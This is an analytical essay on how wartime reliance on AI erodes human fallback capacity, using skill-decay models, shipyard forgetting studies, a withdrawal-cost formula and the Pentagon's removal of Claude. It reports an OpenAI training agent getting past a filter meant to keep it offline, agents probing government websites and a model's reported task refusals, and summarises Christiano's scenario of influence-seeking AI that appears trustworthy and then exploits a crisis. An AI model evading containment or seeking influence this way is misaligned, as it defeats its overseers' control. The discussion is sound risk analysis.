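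The government could start the recovery without withdrawing the AI completely. At the learning and forgetting rates in the main simulations, skill begins to rise from 0.02 once people do about 30 per cent of the work themselves.

### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues are more cautious about the threshold than about recovery. They write that existing evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its predictions of two stable states and a sudden collapse. They regard the threshold as "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact" until someone tests those predictions over time.

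The evidence for the decay rates is also thin. Park and colleagues estimated β from published losses of skill among students, doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation, with only one observed fall for each group. One fall is enough to calculate a rate, but not to show whether skill declines as the equation predicts. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of study. The Polish colonoscopy study they used gives a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week, but the later Norwegian trial found no significant loss and would give a rate close to zero.

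They tested the model mainly on PISA data, using 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the share of each country's population on the internet as a proxy for delegation. Scores tended to fall more steeply where more people were online, as in Finland and Sweden, and rose modestly in Indonesia and Turkey. With three parameters shared by all countries, the model accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores.

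That percentage is less impressive than it looks. Most of the variation in PISA scores is between countries, and Finland scored far above Indonesia throughout. A model with three shared parameters can reproduce that difference only if it starts each country at its own level, and a model with the same starting levels that predicted no change would probably fit quite well. Park and colleagues also prefer their model because the alternatives have 16 or 30 parameters. But most of those parameters are the countries' starting levels, which their model presumably takes from the data without counting them.

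Internet use is also a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate to software, because it includes activities like watching videos, in which they delegate none. The data end in 2022, before most pupils had used an AI chatbot, so they cannot show how AI affects skill. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause. They correctly point out that scores were already falling before Covid-19 closed schools, but 17 points of the 28-point drop came between the 2018 and 2022 tests.

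These results don't show how quickly a grid company would lose skills. Research on factories and shipyards is closer to the wartime case because it measures what whole organisations lose when they stop doing a task.

### What wartime shipyards forgot

During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel. Many yards built almost the same ship and kept detailed records, so economists have long used them to study how organisations learn. Labour hours per ship fell steeply as the yards gained experience.

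Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) used these records to test whether the experience lasted. If it did, older ships would count as much towards a yard's productivity as recent ones. They found that recent ships counted for much more, and concluded that the yards lost knowledge quickly when production slowed. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which draws on a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, kingcnut puts the loss at about 15 to 25 per cent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3 to 14 per cent of its knowledge left after a year.

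For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Peter Thompson (2007) returned to the original records in the National Archives and took account of changes in the mix of ships that each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar vessel becomes less productive for a while, which can look like forgetting. He found much smaller losses than earlier research had reported and concluded that the true rate of forgetting "may well be zero".

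Hidalgo's book, as kingcnut quotes it, gives Thompson's estimate of knowledge loss as 3 to 6 per cent a month and says that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent the yard would lose less than a third, and if the true rate is zero it would lose nothing.

How much the shipyards learned is also less clear than it first seemed. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, added data on the yards' equipment investment and found that estimates of how fast they learned depended heavily on it. Some of the productivity gain also came from lowering quality. A yard that bought better cranes or accepted rougher welding would have needed fewer hours per ship even if nobody had learned anything.

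Research on aircraft factories has produced a similar disagreement. *Learning and Forgetting* found strong evidence that a manufacturer's experience fades and that only part of it carries over to the next version of an aircraft. The economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski studied another manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, where two of them had worked. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, they found that forgetting played a much smaller part once they accounted for other disruptions to the production line.

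An organisation can also lose knowledge when people leave, even if those who stay remember everything. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separates the effects of turnover and skill decay in data on ambulance companies and their staff. It finds losses from turnover as well as sizeable skill decay. Park and colleagues' β covers only skill decay.

None of these studies involved AI, and the shipyards never handed their work to a machine that could carry on without them. But the studies do show how little anyone knows about β. Estimates for the same ships in the same war range from no loss of knowledge to a loss of a quarter each month, and Park and colleagues' model could lead to recovery at one end of that range and collapse at the other. The shipyards also offer some evidence that α can be high. Many workers who had never built a ship before the war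 were building usable ones within months, with experienced shipbuilders to teach them and a government that badly wanted the ships.

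## The choice after the war: rebuild human capacity or keep the AI

When the fighting stops, a government whose power grid runs on an AI system can train people to take the work back, replace the system with another company's, or keep the one it has. It can also combine these options, for example by keeping the system in the cities while crews relearn the work in one rural district.

Only training people restores human fallback capacity, but training is slow, and in the first year the grid company gets little from it except trainees who need supervision. Keeping the present system is easiest because it may not need a decision. The contract renews, the power stays on, and the ministry turns to housing. Such emergency arrangements can last. In the American South, landowners in the flooded counties still used more machinery decades after their workers had left.

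Changing to another AI system lets the government drop a supplier it distrusts without a long period of rationing. It may also cost less, and it gives the government an alternative if a supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But it does not increase the number of people who can run the grid by hand. Someone also has to check that the new system switches the grid safely, and the country lacks people who know how the grid should behave.

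A second AI system protects the country less if it shares a weakness with the first. Suppose each of two systems has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects both, both fail in the same year about once in 1,000 years. Some shared causes are easy to find, such as a data centre that both systems use. Others, such as a flaw that both systems' training methods produce, may stay hidden until both systems fail.

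### What it would cost to switch the AI off

A simple formula shows why a government might put off withdrawal. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for an AI-run grid:

withdrawal cost = V(1 − f)T/2

*V* is the yearly value of the service, *f* is the share of the service that people can provide immediately, and *T* is the number of years until they can provide all of it. When the AI system stops, the country initially loses service worth *V*(1 − *f*) a year. If people take over the rest at a steady pace, the loss falls steadily to zero over *T* years. The average loss is therefore half the initial rate, which is why the formula divides by two.

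| Yearly value of the service | Share people can do at once | Years to full recovery | Withdrawal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.8 | 5 | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.1 | 10 | $45 billion |

Withdrawal costs nine times as much in the second row, although the AI system and the service are the same. Half of the grid work may be simple enough for people to resume quickly, so *f* could be higher than the number of surviving experts suggests. *T* is probably a matter of years, since skill in the delegation model returned far sooner than its developers claimed.

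The assumption of steady recovery is optimistic for a country with few teachers. If people's capacity instead grew by a constant percentage each year, as in the earlier staffing example, most of the improvement would come late. The cost in the second row would rise to about $61 billion, while the cost in the first would barely change. But a grid company could reduce the cost by cutting off the least valuable uses first when it has to ration power, and by withdrawing the AI system one district at a time. The formula also leaves out deaths, which could matter more to the public than the money.

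The same arithmetic can show why a new supplier is so attractive. Suppose another company's AI system could do 90 per cent of the work on the first day and the rest within six months. Changing systems would then cost $250 million. A ministry that considered only the cost of leaving its supplier would find this reassuring, but doing without AI would still cost $45 billion.

A high withdrawal cost also raises the amount of harm a government will tolerate. A government that considered only money would switch the system off once the expected harm of keeping it exceeded the cost of withdrawal. Suppose a serious failure would do $100 billion of damage. If human operators could do 80 per cent of the work, the government would switch the system off when it thought the chance of such a failure was above 5 per cent. If they could do only 10 per cent, it would wait until the chance was above 45 per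 cent.

The difference shrinks if the failure would force the government to switch the system off anyway. It would then face both the damage and the withdrawal, so even the government with few operators should act once the risk of failure reaches about 31 per cent. Hardly any government would accept a risk that high in a new power station, though.

Rivalry between states can have a similar effect. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, suggests that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. It compares this with the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The passage concerns a race to automate AI research,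 in which states would take the risk to gain supremacy. A post-war government may only want to keep its hospitals heated, but it too could accept a danger because giving up the AI seems worse.

### The value of keeping the choice open

The government can run the AI system while paying to maintain the human alternative, so that it can still switch if it later learns something that changes its mind.

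The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why such a choice can be worth paying for. They considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. A planner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but cannot restore it after developing it. A planner who expects to learn more therefore has another reason to wait, because developing now removes the chance to act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

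Closing the training pipeline is the step that a post-war government would find hard to undo. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the government will discover a dangerous fault in the AI system within ten years, and that the fault would eventually do $60 billion of damage. Withdrawing the system would cost $5 billion with the pipeline open and $45 billion with it closed. Both are less than the damage, so the government would withdraw the system either way, and an open pipeline would save it $40 billion. At a one in ten chance, keeping the pipeline open is worth up to $4 billion today.

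If the fault would cause only $30 billion in damage, a government without operators would leave the faulty system running, because withdrawing it would cost more than the fault. A government with operators would pay the $5 billion and withdraw it. In this case, the pipeline would be worth $2.5 billion. A ministry that looked only at today's evidence might value the pipeline at nothing, because the system works and there is no reason to withdraw it.

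Waiting is valuable only if the government might learn something and would act on it. If it would keep the AI system whatever it discovered, continuing to train operators has no value as a way out. Trained operators are also the people best able to notice that the system is routing power badly, so closing the technical college could make it harder to detect a fault as well as to stop relying on the system.

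Training human operators keeps options open, but the government can't get the money back if the AI system turns out to be sound, and the same money could rebuild a water plant. It also has to pay now, while most of the benefit would go to a later government. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore justifies some spending on human operators, but how much depends on probabilities that a ministry would have to guess.

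### Why dependence might become permanent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think people will have more and more to lose by switching AI off. In their account, firms begin by letting AI write emails and handle paperwork, then have it run projects, departments and supply chains. Firms that hold back lose business to their competitors. Once AI-run firms set the pace, others need still more AI to keep up, and events move too fast for managers to supervise the AI.

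The next stage is "irreversible entanglement", in which people come to depend on automated processes for their livelihoods and lose the skills they would need to take over again. Nobody can then halt the AI without cutting off the services people need to live. Governments face the same difficulty with their armed forces, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. As in gradual disempowerment, people keep formal authority but lose effective control through many small decisions, without any AI system having to seize it.

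In the formula, *V* rises because more depends on AI, *f* falls because people forget the work, and *T* lengthens because fewer people can teach it. A war could cause all three changes within months.

This argument depends largely on competition, whose strength varies by sector. A power company usually has no rival in its own region. If it keeps a hundred operators that an AI system could replace, its customers pay slightly more, but they do not leave. An army has a rival, which may be rearming across the border after a ceasefire. The argument is therefore more convincing for air defence than for the grid. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into military command, so it does not treat dependence as a reason for armed forces to hold back from using AI.

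Its comparison with electricity is also less bleak than it sounds, because people control their power grids quite well even though, as the paper notes, societies cannot shut them off without immense harm. People can repair a grid in parts and replace those who run it. Entanglement with AI is dangerous when people can no longer correct the systems they depend on.

Paul Christiano described in 2019 how people might lose that ability. Developers train AI systems by trying huge numbers of variations and keeping whatever performs well. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence for its own sake, and at first they could best gain it by doing their jobs well and looking harmless. A developer who picked the systems that seemed most trustworthy could therefore end up with the ones that were best at appearing trustworthy.

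In Christiano's account, influence-seeking AI systems would occasionally misbehave openly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. People could deal with such cases as long as they could manage without the systems involved. Eventually, he argued, society would become unable to recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, because they would care more about their position after a catastrophe than about staying in people's favour.

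Christiano expected an unrecoverable catastrophe to come at a time of unusual weakness, such as a conflict between states. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail after a local shock. Their failures push other systems further outside the conditions they were trained for, so those systems fail too, and frightened people add to the confusion. He thought people could hardly withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on fragile machines.

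In this argument, war triggers a disaster in a society that already depends on AI, whereas in the argument about lost fallback capacity, war creates the dependence. A country could suffer both if it rebuilt around AI after one war and then faced another. Part of Christiano's mechanism does not require AI systems that seek influence. Ordinary systems could fail in sequence because each depends on the others, as power stations sometimes do in a blackout, and the country would need human operators just as badly.

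In the discussion that followed, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also treated the danger as one that could arise in peacetime and that war would make worse.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. He compared the situation to every national leader launching a coup at the same time. Humanity might not recover from that, but this does not make it likely, because the leaders would need some way to coordinate and to trust each other afterwards.

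Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI risk, replied that a catastrophe might still be the quicker or safer way for such systems to gain more influence. The systems might expect people to unite and take back what they had given up. They might be able to seize a lot of property in the chaos. People might even voluntarily give them more power, hoping the systems could deal with the crisis. He also doubted that the systems would need much coordination, since many military commanders in early twentieth-century China became warlords at around the same time without agreeing to do so. He thought leaders of rich democracies refrain from coups because they have little to gain.

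Ngo thought the answer depended on how powerful the systems were. If each had about as much power as a company has today, they would struggle to cause a catastrophe while other systems opposed them. If each had as much power as a country, causing one would be fairly easy. Dai answered that the main alternative might be hardly better, since the systems could stay peaceful because they expected to end up in control anyway.

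Ngo's objection is persuasive for a single ruined country. A blackout would hurt an AI company that earned money from running the grid, and any AI system that valued its position there. The warlords are also an imperfect parallel, because they already commanded soldiers, while a grid controller can open breakers but has no troops. But governments already hand over power during wars, as Dai says people do in a crisis, and this does not depend on the AI systems having goals.

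A later commenter complained that Christiano's account was too vague to show which shocks a society could recover from. It is unclear from his account whether AI would have to control the armed forces, or only basic infrastructure, before recovery became impossible. If AI controlled infrastructure, recovery would depend in large part on how many people could still run it by hand.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

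In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to remove an AI system from essential work during a war. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that governments normally reserve for firms with links to foreign adversaries. On 27 February he gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

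By then Palantir had built Claude into the Maven Smart System, which commanders were about to use to choose targets in Iran. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Claude's removal in a memo that, according to CBS News, covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that units could apply to keep Claude for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". That condition is close to an official definition of missing human fallback capacity, except that another company's AI would also have counted as an alternative.

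Eleven days later the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then, after a second memo in April, to 29 September.

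Officials and other people close to the work disagree about how the removal went. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC story, quotes former officials and contractors who said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that much of this use ran through Maven.

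The removal therefore took just over seven months, but it may not have needed that long. The war gave commanders a reason to delay, and some units may have hoped the order would lapse because Anthropic was challenging the decision in court. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the time it took showed such systems are "not just plug and play". She had expected removal from Maven to be difficult because Claude was deeply integrated into it.

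The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, and nothing in either account suggests that analysts took the work back. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was even partly right, the quality of the department's work fell little when it changed models. That would make *f* in the formula high for another AI system, but the episode gives almost no information about *f* for people.

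Some staff were coming to rely on AI more during the change. One official told Vincent that subordinates could not bring a piece of work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force them to learn a new skill, but a team under that rule has no chance to practise the old way of working. Another official said that work could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home that took four hours on government computers, where the tools could not yet build agents or work inside an inbox. Much of the department's office work evidently still depended on people.

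Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of its quarrel with Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared other companies to supply AI for its most secret networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, and quotes Michael's aim of "diversity of supply". Officials also wanted to avoid "vendor lock", according to Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks* (2026).

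The Pentagon's eight approved suppliers do not provide eight independent models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly bring computing services, and Nvidia is best known for chips. A fault in one cloud company's data centres could stop several models at once. The models may also make similar mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The wide range suggests that some models could catch others' errors, but even the best were wrong often enough to need checking by someone who knew the subject. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier to eight without a matching increase in evaluation, staff or legal capacity.

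Changing suppliers did not free the Pentagon from every condition it disliked either. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI first agreed to unrestricted use but, after a backlash from staff and the public, hastily added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted.

One of the court rulings shows another way that changing supplier can leave the underlying problem in place. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude once it was running. The court relied on cases in which the model had reportedly refused tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them,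 and on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Any company that trains and updates a model has this last kind of influence over it. A government worried about such influence can spread it across several suppliers, or keep people who can do the work without any of them.

A month before the Washington ruling, a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. A repost of the story, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely”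 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), quotes him as saying that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work. That claim is narrower than the October statement that all use had stopped.

The government also seems to have made an exception in practice where it had no equal substitute. In May, months after Hegseth's order, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was not yet on sale to the public. The BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Mythos models throughout the dispute. Officials may tolerate a supplier they have publicly called a danger if no other supplier can do the same work.

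The United States had major advantages in this case. Its headquarters were intact, it could pay several of the world's leading AI companies, and many of its analysts had learned their jobs before Claude entered government service in 2024. After a long war, a poor country might have only one AI system, no money to replace it, and few people who remembered how to do the work. Withdrawal could take it far longer than seven months, although removing one AI controller from a smaller grid would be simpler than removing AI from a department with thousands of users.

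### Why OpenAI could afford a pause

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its AI systems because it did not trust its controls. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and had put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with access to tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

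Withdrawal was tolerable because little outside OpenAI depended on the systems. Press reports described a halt to training OpenAI's latest models, and did not describe hospitals or power companies losing a service. The pause delayed new products and set OpenAI back against its competitors. In the formula, *V* was small for everyone except OpenAI, and customers could keep using the models they already had.

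Those older models were also AI, so the pause does not show that OpenAI's customers could have managed without AI. If the company had found the same problem in a model already running a national grid, it would have had to choose between leaving the model in place and cutting off the power. An earlier version might have been able to take over, if someone had kept it ready and it did not have the same fault.

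Anthropic made a similar decision on 30 November, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a Ukrainian news report, says that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a substantial concession because he thought the American lead over Chinese developers was usually no more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of that lead. Even a company postponing a model that nobody uses yet can therefore worry about losing ground to rivals, and a government at war would feel that pressure more strongly.

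## How war can preserve or restore human alternatives

The argument about wartime dependence holds only if AI keeps working through the war, and an enemy can attack the data centres, power supplies and communications it relies on. If an AI system that runs a power grid keeps failing, the grid company has a good reason to keep its operators and their manual controls. The operators also get practice whenever the system is down. War can also increase the number of people with useful skills, since armies train medics, mechanics and drone pilots.

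### Attacks on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Zawya's *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, a republished Reuters story, describes this as the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack, citing Amazon's support for the US military.

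AWS designs its services to survive the loss of a data centre. Each region has at least three zones, physically separate but no more than 100 kilometres apart, and work can move between data centres when one fails. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes the IT professor Mike Chapple, who said that losing one data centre would matter little but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. Drones can disable several sites at once, which accidents rarely do, and *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) gives this as the reason the usual safeguards failed.

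Several UAE banks lost digital services at about the same time. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down for two days, but its branches, cash machines and website kept working (Khan, 2026, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*). The bank did not say what had caused the failure, and The National's *Banks can't afford to fall behind on AI* (2026) still gave no confirmed link to the drone strikes in August. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the AWS outage had affected financial institutions. The outage also hit the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat, according to the business news outlet EnterpriseAM, which lost its own website. Its staff moved the website to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from their office systems.

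Iranian banks had worse trouble. In March a missile destroyed the Tehran building that housed the digital security centre of Bank Sepah, which pays military salaries, and killed several employees. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* reports that customers of Sepah and another large bank could then use only card services. Iran's central bank issued a 10-million-rial note to "ensure public access to cash", according to Fortune (2026), but a former US Treasury official said that the country was already very short of cash. In June online services at four large banks failed for at least six days. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's four major banks face sixth day of service hacks* (2026) describes customers queuing at branches while officials, who had first blamed a cyberattack, began blaming a technical fault.

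These were ordinary digital services, not AI systems, but an AI system that runs in a data centre would be just as exposed. Customers could fall back on branches because the banks still had them, along with staff who knew how to serve people there. The queues in Iran suggest that the branches could not handle everyone who normally banked online.

The damage to the data centres lasted much longer than the interruption for most users. In September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or one of its three UAE zones, and that the damage exceeded what it had designed its services to withstand. Yet The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before the region became unavailable in April. Customers who had not moved in time lost data.

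Attacks like these would give human operators little practice. Two days without a banking app is about half a per cent of a year, far less than the outage time that preserved skill in Park and colleagues' model. And most bank customers could wait two days, so nobody had to do the app's work by hand.

A country might find AI harder to move than a bank's website. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that computing capacity for running AI was already scarce. An AI system that ran a Gulf country's grid from Europe would also depend on long-distance cables. The week before the strikes, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that Iran and its allies could attack data centres, their power supplies and fibre-optic chokepoints.

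### Field telephones and other old methods in Ukraine

Jamming and eavesdropping have brought old equipment back into use in Ukraine. Before the Ukrainian offensive of 2023, BBC's *Ukraine war* described a mortar team that took calls on a wind-up field telephone because Russian forces could detect mobile phones and radios. One common model, the TA-57, dates from 1957. According to Coffee or Die, an American magazine about military life, the caller turns a crank that powers a small generator and alerts the person at the other end of the wire, and the two then talk on battery power. The telephone sends no radio signal, so an enemy cannot jam it from a distance.

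In 2024 a Ukrainian military spokesman said that Russian assault groups near Kharkiv were carrying spools of wire as they advanced because Ukrainian jamming had left them no other way to communicate. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops in Kharkiv resort to wired communication* (2024) reports his view that the wire worked badly under heavy shelling. He had a reason to play down the enemy's methods, but wire is clearly better suited to a trench than to a moving attack.

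Russian forces provided a larger test in February 2026, when they lost access to Starlink. The Moscow Times (2026) quotes a pro-war Telegram channel that complained of a return to wired internet, Wi-Fi and radio. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that Russian units could still communicate but made decisions more slowly and coordinated their fire less well. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days. That count comes from one side and covers a single week, and the number of attacks can fall for many reasons. Still, it is consistent with Russian forces falling back on older methods within days and fighting less effectively with them.

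People have gone back to older kinds of work as well as older equipment. In early 2024, Ukrainian forces were short of soldiers and ammunition and increasingly relied on intercepting Russian radio conversations to learn of attacks in advance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Detecting Russian 'carrots' and 'tea bags'* (2024). A Ukrainian colonel who studied at the US Army War College argued that drones could not replace rockets and artillery. He explained on the college's podcast, War Room (2026), that older and simpler weapons often cope better with electronic warfare.

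Few of these cases involved people taking work back from AI. When a field telephone replaces a radio, for example, the mortar team still decides where to fire. But the cases show that an army can quickly revive an old method if it still has the equipment and someone who can use it. Ukraine's army had never retired its field telephones, and the electricity distributors attacked in 2015 had never removed their manual controls.

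### Ground-based navigation at Tartu

Interference with satellite navigation (GPS) cut the air link between Tartu, Estonia's second-largest city, and Helsinki for five weeks in 2024. Pilots landing at Tartu relied mainly on GPS, although they could land by sight in good weather, according to ERR News' *Finnair plane aborts landing at Tartu airport due to GPS interference*. Two Finnair flights had to turn back on 25 and 26 April, and the airline suspended the route from 29 April. DW's *Russia accused of GPS jamming after aircraft disrupted* reports that Estonia's foreign minister blamed Russia, which had not commented.

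The replacement was distance measuring equipment (DME), a radio system that does not need satellites. An aircraft sends a signal to a ground station and works out its distance from the time the reply takes to arrive. Its flight computer can calculate its position from the distances to two stations.

Estonia's air navigation service had begun using this method in March for aircraft at three kilometres and above, according to newstodate's *GPS jamming increasing threat to civil aviation* (2024). It then had to check that the signals were good enough at lower altitudes, and on 16 May Estonian Air Navigation Services (2024) announced that they were. From 1 June suitably equipped aircraft could use DME to land at Tartu, and Finnair returned the next day. The airport kept its GPS procedures, and Visit Tartu's *Finnair resumes flights to Tartu* (2024) notes that only some of the approaches could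 work without GPS.

The repair was quick because part of the system already existed and Estonia was at peace, with its engineers at work and nobody bombing its ground stations. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, says that most airports can operate without GPS but that several in northern Norway also rely on it entirely for landings. The foundation's *Second Finnair flight turns back from Tartu due to GPS interference* (2024) presents the incident as evidence that jamming is making aviation less safe.

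The Tartu case is good evidence that interference can make an organisation restore an alternative it had neglected. It is weaker evidence that interference can restore human fallback capacity, because DME is also an automatic system and the pilots still relied on their flight computers. A grid company that responded to jamming in the same way might add a second data link to its AI system without training any operators.

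### The people a war trains

Ukraine has trained large numbers of people for jobs that hardly existed before the invasion. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, said in 2023 that the country had trained more than 10,000 drone pilots. Brigades have since formed units for ground robots that scout, attack and carry supplies, according to Ukrinform's *Frontline “Couriers”*. Ukrainians also build and repair drones in workshops close to the front.

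Skill makes a large difference in flying drones. A drone operator told the BBC in 2023 that his brigade might lose three or four drones a day, but that a small commercial drone could last two to three weeks in skilful hands. Pilots who steer by watching a video feed could keep flying if every AI system in the country failed, while those who have only chosen targets on a screen and let software steer would be much less use without it.

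Medics and repair crews matter more than drone pilots to a country's civilian fallback capacity. A medic who has learned to stop heavy bleeding can do it without AI, and could work in an ambulance or a hospital after the war. Electricians who have repaired the same substation after several attacks will know its equipment very well. But restoring power to a region also requires grid operators to decide which lines to switch on and in what order. Repair crews do not learn this by replacing transformers, and training many drone pilots does not make up for the loss of grid operators.

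War can make new skills obsolete as quickly as it creates them. A Ukrainian veteran who commanded a machine-gun platoon in the first phase of the invasion told DW that drones had since made almost everything he did then impossible. Drone pilots' skills could lose their value in the same way if software can eventually fly as well as they do.

### How jamming can lead to more AI

Armed forces can respond to jamming by giving more work to AI. A radio-controlled drone needs a link to carry video to the pilot and commands back, and a jammer can break that link. Kirichenko (2025), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?*, writes that both sides in Ukraine first turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. They then began to develop drones with onboard AI, which can find and strike a target with little human help even under heavy jamming.

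These two responses have opposite effects on human skill. A cable keeps the pilot in control all the way to the target, so the pilot keeps practising. Onboard AI takes over when the signal fails, often during the hardest part of the flight. The drone no longer depends on a network, but its users depend more on AI, and the enemy can no longer force a return to manual piloting by jamming the link.

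A power company could make the same choice. If attacks kept cutting off an AI system in a distant data centre, the company could buy one that runs on a computer in its own control room. The new system would keep working when the cables failed, so the operators would lose the practice that outages had given them. The local system would probably be less capable than a model in a large data centre, and it would still need power. If the company installed the same software everywhere, one fault could still make several sites fail at once.

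Governments can also respond to attacks by protecting data centres. The UAE is reconsidering its plan to build one of the world's largest AI campuses on a single site in Abu Dhabi. Officials now expect to spread the project across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a republished Reuters story based mainly on anonymous sources. They are considering underground buildings, air defences, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive military data. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

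Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of the campus's partners, says its first phase will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. If that happens, Iran's attacks will have led to AI that is harder to interrupt, just as many more organisations begin to rely on it.

Reviving old methods at the front may also do little for civilian services. Armies keep spare equipment and train for failures because they expect an enemy to cause them. A bank has less reason to do so, and after an outage it may find a second cloud region cheaper than more branches. Its app would then fail less often, which could make closing branches easier to justify.

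### What decides the outcome

Frequent interruptions can preserve human skill, but only if people do the work while the AI is down. Grid operators would have to, because a city cannot wait days for electricity in winter. The interruptions also have to continue, because a company will put up with them for a few months if it expects them to stop. If it expects years of them, it will either keep its operators in practice or buy an AI system that needs no outside connection.

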